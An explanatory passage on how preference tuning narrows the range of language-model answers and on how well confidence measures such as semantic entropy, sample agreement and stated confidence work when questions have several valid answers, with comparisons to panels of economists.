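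The rule can also make a model give one answer almost every time when raters only slightly prefer it. Suppose the pretrained model gives 25 and 30 degrees equal probability, and 60% of raters prefer the answer with 25. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β = 1, the tuned model would split 60–40, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it would split 98–2. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that common settings, including a low β, define a target concentrated on few answers. Training can therefore reduce a model's variety even when it works as intended.

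Real training only approximates the ideal solution, which may narrow the range of answers further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where a checker marks each answer as valid or invalid, and a model that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. As β shrinks, any gain in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs the loss of variety. A model that repeats one valid answer then scores higher than a model that gives varied answers but occasionally an invalid one. This is a qualitative prediction from the mathematics, not a measure of how often this happens in practice.

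The formula doesn't make narrowing inevitable, though. If raters prefer the rarest answer, 35 degrees, by half a point, then β = 0.5 gives probabilities of about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. Their entropy is 1.54 bits, slightly more than the 1.49 before tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that with supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method in which a model learns to imitate example answers, some answers were too similar and others too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Preference tuning would generally narrow answers only if the reward favoured answers that were already common.

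### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that it does. They point to psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure, and take text that is easy to process for more truthful. If raters carry these habits into their work, they will favour the more typical of two equally good answers, a tendency that the paper calls typicality bias. (It also proposes a remedy, which is to ask the model for several answers with probabilities.)

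To see what the bias would do, split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

The r_true part is the answer's real usefulness. The other part measures how probable the answer was before tuning, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the tuned model gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

because exp((α/β) ln π₀) is the same as π₀ to the power α/β. The algebra is correct, and its consequence is easiest to see when all the answers are equally useful. Without the bias, tuning would then leave their relative probabilities alone. With it, tuning raises each original probability to a power greater than 1.

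If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the power is 3. Cubing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 when rescaled to sum to 1. So even if raters consider all three angles equally good, the trained model would recommend 25 degrees nearly four times out of five. For a single choice like this one, the effect is the same as lowering the sampling temperature to a third of its value.

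The main evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and finds that people tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α is 0.57 when predictability is measured with the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. At these values, an answer whose lead in predictability over its rival is one standard deviation above average is 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than one whose lead is one standard deviation below average. A cruder check on four preference datasets, which didn't hold correctness constant, found that five smaller pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62% of pairs.

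However, some of the measured bias towards predictable answers may be good judgement by raters, because the more predictable of two correct answers may also be clearer or better organised. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which very improbable text was often defective, although quality also fell when text was very probable.

The estimate of α also doesn't match the formula, because it comes from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the power for an answer of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for a 100-token answer, which would barely change the split between chisel angles. The power of 3 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any actual model. The evidence supports a bias towards familiar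 text, but its effect on a recommendation in a long answer is unknown.

Raters may rely on familiarity most when they have no real preference, as when someone who knows nothing about chisels has to pick between 25 and 30 degrees. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when unsure raters have to choose, their ratings may not reflect any preference, and that hurried raters may rely on superficial features. Replacing human raters with models wouldn't necessarily help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes research in which model judges favoured text that they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. More reassuringly, the paper itself found that tuning made a model's writing more predictable but hardly increased the model's preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge.

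A reward model can add errors of its own by scoring equally good answers differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs of answers. Scores from reward models and model judges tracked human ratings less well when people considered the answers similar in quality or disagreed about their quality. Some of the drop for similar answers is expected, because nearly equal ratings leave little variation for the scores to track. But if a reward model gives one of two equally good answers a higher score for no reason, the tuning formula amplifies that difference as it would a real one.

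### How alike are the answers of finished models?

*Artificial Hivemind* takes its title from a larger experiment on the answers themselves. Jiang and colleagues extracted 26,070 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots. More than half involved creative writing, while 23.5% concerned developing a skill, the category closest to advice about chisels. They put 100 of these questions to over 70 models, 25 of which the main paper covers in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1.

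The comparison used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8. Answers to different questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

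Sampling more randomly made little difference. At a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less probable than the most likely one, 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81 despite coming from different companies. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers appeared to form two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

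Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less striking than they look. Any two sensible answers to one question share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, so they are more alike than answers to two unrelated questions. Jiang and colleagues describe the cross-question figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

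The re-evaluation therefore uses a stricter comparison, between answers to the *same* question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find such pairs, a language model sorted answers to 15 questions by their main idea, and a clustering algorithm grouped the answers to 50 questions by their embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 when the language model sorted them and 0.72 when the algorithm grouped them. Between 20 and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, so a score of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers make the same point.

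Part of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same question had a similarity above 0.8, roughly two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about twelve topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the original result, so repetition on this measure is not confined to the older models.

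They reject the description of two clusters, but the answers they found are hardly more varied. A language model labelled what each of 750 new answers compared time to, and 80.5% included a river and 13.6% a weaver. Some answers offered several metaphors. In 2,150 answers supplied by Jiang and colleagues, 90.2% included the river and only 3.3% included weaving. One dominant idea with many rare alternatives looks more like a tuned model's 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05 than like two clusters. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because it produced the most repetitive answers within a model of all twelve topics.

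Schaeffer and colleagues do not establish whether people would give more varied answers than the models. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, so a model that uses it constantly may be exaggerating a human habit or just copying it. Finding out requires giving people the same prompts. The researchers tried this on a small scale but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

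Yang and colleagues, who use a second group of people as the benchmark for coverage, make such a comparison for other tasks. Besides unusual uses for objects, they tested writing Harry Potter fan fiction and listing words with unrelated meanings. At a temperature of 1, five open models covered on average 53% of the human fan fiction and 55% of the human word answers, while the second human sample covered about 89% of each. The gap was widest for unusual answers. When the models' output was pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and the combined pool still covered less than the second human sample.

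These results show that the models gave a narrower range of answers than people did. But the five models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, and the tasks reward invention instead of expertise, so the size of the gap may not carry over to advice on a craft such as woodworking. Comparing finished models with people also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues leave that question to future research, and list the pretraining data and memorisation among the other possible causes.

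### Early reports on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Concern about narrowing dates back to models that were retired long ago. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in place of human participants. They ran each study about 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1. In six of the 14, the model gave practically the same answer every time, which left too little variation to analyse. These six studies included moral dilemmas and questions about politics and money, on which people differ widely.

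The uniform answers didn't always reflect a stable opinion. When asked about its politics, GPT-3.5 gave a conservative answer in 99.6% of runs, but a liberal one in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Most of the other uniform answers stayed the same when the order changed.

Newer models show this behaviour on some questions but not others. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images on a range of choices. Nearly all the models overwhelmingly chose a positively worded option over one that mentioned a "10% failure rate". Most also strongly preferred an item labelled "Only 1 left". Price tags had much less influence, and preferences on profession, age and gender varied from model to model. These tasks differ from those Park and colleagues used, so the results can't show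 whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2023.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely, but less closely after further training. One possible explanation follows from the tuning formula. If tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.88 without adding any knowledge, a model that was right half the time stays just as accurate but becomes heavily overconfident.

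That result comes from one model from 2023 and doesn't show how tuning affects current ones. The recent tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 measured the confidence that the finished models stated in words, not the probabilities behind their answers. But Fable 5's good result on the plainer questions suggests that a model can report its confidence fairly accurately after modern training, at least on questions with an answer key.

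## What a model's confidence measures when several answers are valid

Asking a model for a percentage is only one way researchers judge how sure it is. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes the confidence a model states from the confidence an observer infers. An observer can infer confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, how often its repeated answers agree, or how many different meanings those answers contain. All these signals are easiest to interpret when a question has one right answer.

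### Four signals of confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability of generating it, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives "25" a probability of 0.5 and then "degrees" a probability of 0.9, the answer "25 degrees" has a probability of 0.45. Long answers score low because more probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead (here the square root of 0.45, or 0.67). Both scores apply only to one exact wording. If the model follows "25" with "°" the rest of the time, "25°" has a separate probability of 0.05, although it means the same thing.

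Using word probabilities to measure confidence also assumes that a question has one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that splits its probability equally among N equally good answers. Each answer has a probability of 1/N, so the usual uncertainty score, −log(1/N), equals log N. The score therefore rises with the number of good answers, even though the model gives no probability to bad ones.

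Anyone with a chatbot can measure agreement among repeated samples, because it requires only the answers. You ask the same question ten times, and each answer's score is the share of the ten responses that match it. If five samples recommend 25 degrees, three recommend 30 and two recommend 35, the scores are 50%, 30% and 20%. The method assumes that a model that has learned the correct answer will keep repeating it.

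*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a confidence score based on repeated sampling can be too low when a question has several valid answers. The score is the share of samples that give a particular answer. Asked to name the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model says acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, so acetaminophen scores 0.9. Asked to name any over-the-counter headache drug, the model says acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. It is still right in 18 of 20 samples, but acetaminophen scores only 0.3.

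Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning before it measures their spread, so "25 degrees" and "a 25° bevel" count as the same answer. Two answers usually go into one group if each implies the other. If nₖ of the n samples fall into group k, then

H = −Σₖ (nₖ/n) log₂(nₖ/n)

Semantic entropy groups a model's sampled answers by meaning, then applies the same entropy formula as for a panel's votes, with samples in place of voters. Some versions also use the model's probabilities for the answers. The result is a single number, in bits, for the whole question. Grouping prevents different ways of writing the same answer from raising the entropy, but a second meaning still counts as uncertainty, even when both answers are valid.

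To measure stated confidence, a researcher asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the model writes a number or a phrase. The numbers for three valid answers don't have to add up to 100%. A model might give 25 degrees a 95% because the angle is defensible, or a 50% because half of all woodworkers would choose another angle. Either number fits a fair reading of the question. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Danny Oppenheimer of Carnegie Mellon University as saying that researchers still don't know exactly how AI estimates its confidence.

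### What ten samples can hide

Suppose a model is asked a question ten times and gives one answer five times, a second three times and a third twice, for a semantic entropy of 1.49 bits. If the question was about the angle at which a particular factory grinds a particular chisel, at least five of the ten answers are wrong, and the model is probably guessing. If it was about which angle suits general work, all ten may be good advice. The entropy is the same in both cases because it is calculated only from the counts.

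Now suppose all ten samples recommend 25 degrees. The entropy is zero and agreement is 100%, the best possible scores. Those scores would be appropriate if the question asked for the factory angle and the model had learned it correctly. But if the question is which angle to use, half of the twenty invented woodworkers would still choose a different one. Both scores measure how consistent the model's answers are with each other, without taking expert opinion into account.

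Preference tuning can create this false certainty. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, tuning lowers the entropy from 1.49 to about 0.65 bits and raises the chance that all ten samples say "25 degrees" from 0.1% to about 28%. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, so a score based on samples means little unless the researcher also reports the temperature.

### More right answers, less confidence

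To study how confidence signals behave when several answers are correct, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions that each have one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions cover awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. Each asks for a single example, such as one person who received a particular award between two dates. Widening the range of dates adds correct answers but leaves the wording almost unchanged.

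The researchers tried 15 ways of measuring confidence on models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Word probabilities, averaged per token | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
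| Semantic entropy, converted to confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

The model was right more often on questions with more correct answers, but its confidence fell on every measure in the table. Agreement was close to accuracy on single-answer questions but almost 26 points below it on questions with six answers. Stated confidence hardly changed and was far too high throughout.

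Agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5.6 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates between them. Judging by agreement would therefore penalise the larger model for producing a wider range of correct answers.

Confidence was steadier when the researchers showed Llama 3.1 70B its own answer alongside other candidates and asked whether that answer was true. It stayed at about 88%, however many correct answers the question had. This makes sense because checking whether someone won an award doesn't require choosing among the winners.

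A steady score can still be a poor guide to errors. Wang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 50%. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, the better version of the check scored 71.1%, agreement scored 75.3%, and stated confidence scored 55.8%.

Wang and colleagues propose a repair called semantic confidence aggregation. In its simplest form, it adds up the model's probabilities for all the answers it sampled:

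confidence = Σ p(s), over the sampled answers s

If three valid angles have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, adding them once each gives a total of 1, and the model counts as fully confident. This method scored 76.7% on the mixed questions, 1.4 points better than agreement. It scored 80.5% on single-answer questions, so it is still less accurate when the number of correct answers varies. AUROC measures only whether the confidences are in the right order. Halving every confidence would make a calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged, so these results don't show that answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

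The repair is unlikely to help much with the chisel question. A model guessing between three factory angles, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, also gets a total of 1. Adding up probabilities reveals guessing only when the guesses are spread over many answers. If a model gives a hundred names 1% each, ten samples cover at most 10%. The researchers' results fit this explanation. A version that rescaled the sampled probabilities to add up to 1 gave every question the same confidence, so it scored exactly 50%.

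### Ignorance and uncertainty in the question

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric* if it would remain even for a model with perfect knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty can come from chance, as with the age at which a particular person will die. For language models, it can also come from the question, as when a detail is missing. The right response depends on the source of the uncertainty. A model can look up a missing fact, ask about a missing detail, or give one of the valid answers if a clear question has several.

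Disagreement among experts can reflect aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. It is aleatoric when the experts differ in taste, and epistemic when the evidence is unsettled for both the experts and the model.

Goloburda and colleagues tested how existing signals respond to different kinds of uncertainty, using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer and another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out essential information, for example by asking which club was the first to win "those tournaments" without naming them. The researchers applied 16 methods to four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

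Valid variety raised the uncertainty scores, so correct answers looked more like mistakes. On unclear questions, the models tended to pick one interpretation and answer with apparent confidence. Their uncertainty was lower there than on questions they had answered wrongly, which made the missing detail hard to detect. (The comparison is with wrong answers, so it doesn't mean that unclear questions scored lower than clear ones.)

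To measure the practical effect, the researchers discarded the answers each method rated most uncertain and checked how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the worst answers were discarded first, and 0 means the method did no better than discarding at random. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on questions with one right answer, 0.429 on those with several, and 0.444 on a mixture of clear and unclear questions. Stated confidence fell further between questions with one right answer and those with several, from 0.611 to 0.262. When all three kinds of question appeared together, no method scored above 0.426.

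The results behind these averages differed widely between models. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, semantic entropy worked about as well with several right answers as with one. But the published figures imply that semantic entropy's average score fell from about 0.60 to 0.25 for the two most accurate models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that models with more knowledge alternate between more correct answers.

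The models almost never asked what an unclear question meant. GPT-4.1 never did, and Llama 3.1 8B asked most often, at 3.5%. However, the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer, so these figures don't measure how often they would ask in an ordinary conversation.

If uncertainty scores reflect both a model's ignorance and a question's ambiguity, knowing how ambiguous a question is should make errors easier to predict. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos tested this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), using six uncertainty measures, five open models and three sets of questions. High uncertainty predicted errors well on clear questions but poorly on ambiguous ones. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to estimate how ambiguous each question was, and used its estimate when predicting errors.

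Adding the ambiguity estimate helped, though often only a little. On AmbigQA, a dataset in which over half the questions are ambiguous, it raised the score of semantic entropy for Qwen3 14B from 0.421 to 0.513 on a scale from random to perfect. With all six measures combined, the score rose only from 0.555 to 0.571. One question was how many levels Pac-Man has, and the answer can be 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty levels off. The ambiguity estimate lowered the predicted chance of error on this question from 73.8% to almost zero. Yet the classifier had given the question only a 53% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

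One of their datasets is especially close to the problem of divided experts, because it contains yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. If both answers have support, the scoring accepts either, so a model can't be wrong. An error predictor that is told which questions are contested therefore has most of the information it needs. When the researchers supplied the true labels, the score for Qwen3 14B with all six measures rose from 0.499 to 0.967. The test set has only 100 questions, and the scoring accepts an unqualified "yes" to a contested question even if the model is far too confident in it.

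Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested a measure meant to isolate ignorance. They showed the model earlier answers and asked the question again, on the theory that a model that knows the answer won't be swayed. On AmbigQA with Qwen3 14B, the measure scored 0.014, almost the same as discarding answers at random. They also cite a proof by Tim Tomov and colleagues that measures based on agreement are guaranteed to track ignorance only when the question itself contains no uncertainty.

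### Counting interpretations instead of answers

Some methods try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by writing several clarified versions of a question and asking a model to answer each one. They then calculate

uncertainty in the question = H(answers) − average H(answers to each version)

The earlier mortising and paring example used the same calculation, and the missing detail accounted for 0.57 of the 1.49 bits. These methods would treat the rest as the model's ignorance, though in the example it came from disagreement among experts.

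*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) objects that the answers also depend on what the model knows. A model that has learned only one angle will recommend it for both uses, so the calculation shows no ambiguity. If a model answers two phrasings of the same question differently, the calculation can show ambiguity where there is none.

Their alternative groups the clarified versions by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, optionally weighting each interpretation by how likely it is. It doesn't use the answers, so if mortising and paring are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit whichever angles the model would recommend.

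Nahum and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B on ordinary questions, questions about images and requests for database queries. Their best method for detecting ambiguous inputs had an average AUROC of 63.34%, compared with 60.85% for the best method that used answers, and it needed far fewer output tokens. The improvement is small, and 63% is still much closer to chance than to reliable detection. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AmbigQA, the answer-based approach scored slightly higher, at 72.0% to 71.5%.

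Nahum and colleagues tested whether the methods separate ignorance from ambiguity by checking whether the two scores were correlated. With methods that used answers, the correlation reached about 0.5 in some cases. Measuring ambiguity from interpretations significantly weakened the correlation in 62% of 32 comparisons, and in another 16% the remaining correlation was not statistically different from zero. The test assumes that the two kinds of uncertainty are independent, but some correlation might be real if questions about obscure topics also tend to be vague.

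The new method explicitly excludes questions that are fully specified but have several valid answers. Once a woodworker has said the chisel is for mortising, the question may have only one interpretation. The entropy is then zero, even though the experts in the example still disagreed about the angle.

Another approach is to detect ambiguity from a model's internal activations before it answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of models reading clear and vague medical questions. A system that asked for clarification when the classifier flagged a question improved accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four open models. However, a language model wrote the vague questions by rewording clear ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the rewording. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise this concern about similar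 research. On AmbigQA, they found that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 71 to 73%, compared with 54% for semantic entropy.

### Chatbots on forecasts and drawings

Stated confidence can be fairly accurate even when nobody knows the answer yet. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots and people to predict the winners of American football games during the 2023–24 season. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% right and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. For nine categories at the 2024 Oscars, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated an average of 5.83 correct predictions and made 5.20, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra estimated 6.13 and made 6.13.

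The chatbots were much worse at distinguishing right football predictions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.60 for Bard, though people did no better, at 0.52. The Oscars result is also less reliable than it looks, because all 15 runs of each chatbot predicted the same nine awards, so one surprise winner could have changed the result of every run.

In a drawing game, players had to identify what 20 quick sketches showed, so the answers already existed. ChatGPT-4 predicted 13.23 correct answers and got 12.50, but afterwards estimated 16.07. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10.03, got 0.93 and then estimated 14.40. People were also slightly overconfident at first, predicting an average of 13.10 and getting 12.38, but their average estimate afterwards was closer, at 12.87.

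These results don't show that chatbots handle chance better than ignorance, because forecasting and recognising sketches require different skills, and most of the model versions changed between tasks. The chatbots also date from 2024 or earlier. Every game, award and sketch had one right answer in the end, so testing whether stated confidence falls when experts disagree requires different data, such as the votes of a panel of economists.

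## Comparison with panels of economists

The best record of such votes comes from the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago. Since 2011 it has asked panels of leading academic economists whether they agree with short statements on subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. Panellists choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. They can also say they have no opinion.

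*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares these votes with answers from 15 language models. The working paper covers 885 propositions, 179 economists and 45,983 individual responses, which seem to include "no opinion" replies. The models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, range from old ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model got the same prompt, with instructions to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of the five options, explain the choice in a sentence or two, and report its confidence from 1 to 10. Each model answered each proposition once, at a temperature of zero.

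The table shows how often the economists and the models gave each answer, in percent. The second column leaves out the economists who had no opinion, because the models didn't have that option.

| | All economists | Economists with an opinion | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agree | 33.3 | 40.6 | 59.9 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
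| Uncertain | 21.0 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
| Disagree | 11.6 | 14.1 | 24.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| No opinion | 17.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Mean confidence (1–10) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 7.47 | 6.49 | 8.41 |

The models almost never chose "strongly agree", but they reported much more confidence than the economists did (7.47 against 5.78). A reader who saw only the chosen answers would think the models held mild views and would miss how much confidence they reported.

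Gürdal and Torul suspect that preference tuning suppresses the strongest answer. As evidence, they used an embedding model to measure how similar the models' written reasons were to five reference statements for each proposition, one typical of each answer. By this measure, "strongly agree" had an average probability of 22.3%.

That figure is weak evidence of hidden conviction. The method turns similarities into probabilities with a temperature of 0.01, which greatly magnifies small differences. With only two statements, similarities of 0.71 and 0.70 would become probabilities of 73% and 27%. For all 15 models, the method also matched the economists' modal vote less often than the model's direct answers did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the reference statements, and Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that this may favour Anthropic's models. The figures for the chosen answers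 and the stated confidence don't depend on those statements.

### Does confidence fall as economists divide?

If a model can identify contested questions, its confidence should be lower on them. To test this, Gürdal and Torul numbered the five answers from 1 to 5 and calculated the standard deviation of the economists' votes on each proposition. They then rescaled each model's confidence to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line to it against that standard deviation.

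The slope was −0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most responsive model, and −0.07 for Grok 4.1. So when the standard deviation rises by half a point, Claude's confidence falls by 12.5 percentage points on average, and Grok's by 3.5.

Two hypothetical panels of twenty economists illustrate a half-point difference in standard deviation. In the first, four strongly agree, twelve agree and four are uncertain, for a standard deviation of 0.63. In the second, four strongly agree, eight agree, two are uncertain and six disagree, for a standard deviation of 1.12. "Agree" is the most common answer in both, but its share falls from 60% to 40%. If confidence were meant to match that share, it should fall by 20 percentage points, so even Claude's confidence would fall too little here. But the right drop depends on how the votes change, and the study doesn't calculate a target slope.

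The standard deviation is also an imperfect measure of disagreement. If ten economists agree and ten strongly agree, it is 0.5. If ten strongly agree and ten strongly disagree, it is 2, although both panels split 50–50. If every economist answers "uncertain", the standard deviation is zero and the proposition would count as settled. A model that reported low confidence on it would then seem to have missed a consensus, even though the economists were uncertain too.

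Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 chose "uncertain" more often on questions where the economists disagreed more, while Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly ever chose it, however divided the panel was. Confidence scores alone would not show this difference.

A separate test measured how steeply a model's rate of matching the economists' most common vote rose with its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of 1, meaning that answers with 10 points more confidence would match 10 points more often. On the third of the propositions that drew the most disagreement, the slope was 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.65 for Grok 4 and close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Grok 4's confidence was higher on answers that were more likely to match, but the difference was too small. For the last two models, confidence was not useful for predicting which answers would differ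 from the panel's.

The models' answers were also further from the modal vote when economists disagreed more. Averaged over the models, a half-point rise in the standard deviation of the economists' votes went with an extra 0.22 points of distance on the five-point scale. Some of this is because the modal vote is less stable when economists are split. If eight agree and seven disagree, two changes of mind can move the modal answer two places along the scale, so a model's answer that had been counted as right would now be counted as wrong.

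Values may be another reason models and economists diverge. Every model matched the economists' most common vote less often on propositions about what governments *should* do than on the others, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. But Gürdal and Torul sorted the propositions by keyword, and only 134 of the 885 fell into the "should" group.

### Why the economists had worse calibration scores

Gürdal and Torul found that 13 of the 15 models had a lower expected calibration error than the economists, whose error was 0.218, and 14 had a better Brier score. Most models did better on these measures even though the results so far make the models look overconfident and the economists more modest.

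Both measures treat a confidence of 7 out of 10 as a 70% chance of matching the most common vote. The table shows the economists and five of the models.

| | Mean confidence | Matched the modal vote | Confidence minus match rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 5.4 points | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 3.8 points | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 6.0 points | 0.101 |
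| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 20.2 points | 0.206 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 56.8% | 23.0 points | 0.232 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 38.9 points | 0.391 |

Gürdal and Torul reply that the models are well calibrated on settled questions but severely miscalibrated on contested ones, and that the settled questions dominate the average. As evidence, they sort the propositions into 26 topics and find that on some of the most contested topics, especially in finance and macroeconomics, the models' match rate fell below 40% while their confidence stayed high.

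This reply may explain why the models' overall scores look good, but it doesn't explain the economists' poor score. Gürdal and Torul also don't report calibration error separately for settled and contested questions, for either the models or the economists, so we can't tell whether the economists would do better than the models on the contested ones.

The economists' calibration error is large because their match rate peaked at moderate confidence and fell among those who were surest, who often held minority views. Suppose half the answers come with 35% confidence and half with 80%, and both groups match the modal vote 52% of the time. Average confidence is then 5.5 points above the match rate. But the first group's confidence is 17 points below its match rate, and the second's is 28 points above. Calibration error averages the sizes of these gaps, which gives 22.5 points, or 0.225. These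 figures are invented, but they are close to the economists' real ones.

Gemini 3.0 Flash had almost the same calibration error as the economists, but for a different reason. Its average confidence was 20.2 points above its match rate, and this gap accounts for nearly all of its error. Judged by this gap alone, 14 of the 15 models were more overconfident than the economists, and GPT-5.2 was less overconfident.

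Both comparisons share the weakness of defining the right answer as the most common vote. An economist who reports confidence of 9 out of 10 while disagreeing with most colleagues is sure of her own argument, and isn't predicting that they will share it. Her answer is still scored as a confident mistake, and would be even if later evidence proved her right.

The modal standard favours any system that looks for the majority view, as it favoured forecast A over forecast B in the chisel example. Thirteen of the models matched the modal vote more often than the economists' 52.4%, but this doesn't make them better economists, because a mode calculated from dozens of votes leaves out most individual quirks and a middle-of-the-road answer matches it easily. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, similarly points out that a model can agree with an average of expert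 ratings more than two experts agree with each other, without having outperformed either of them.

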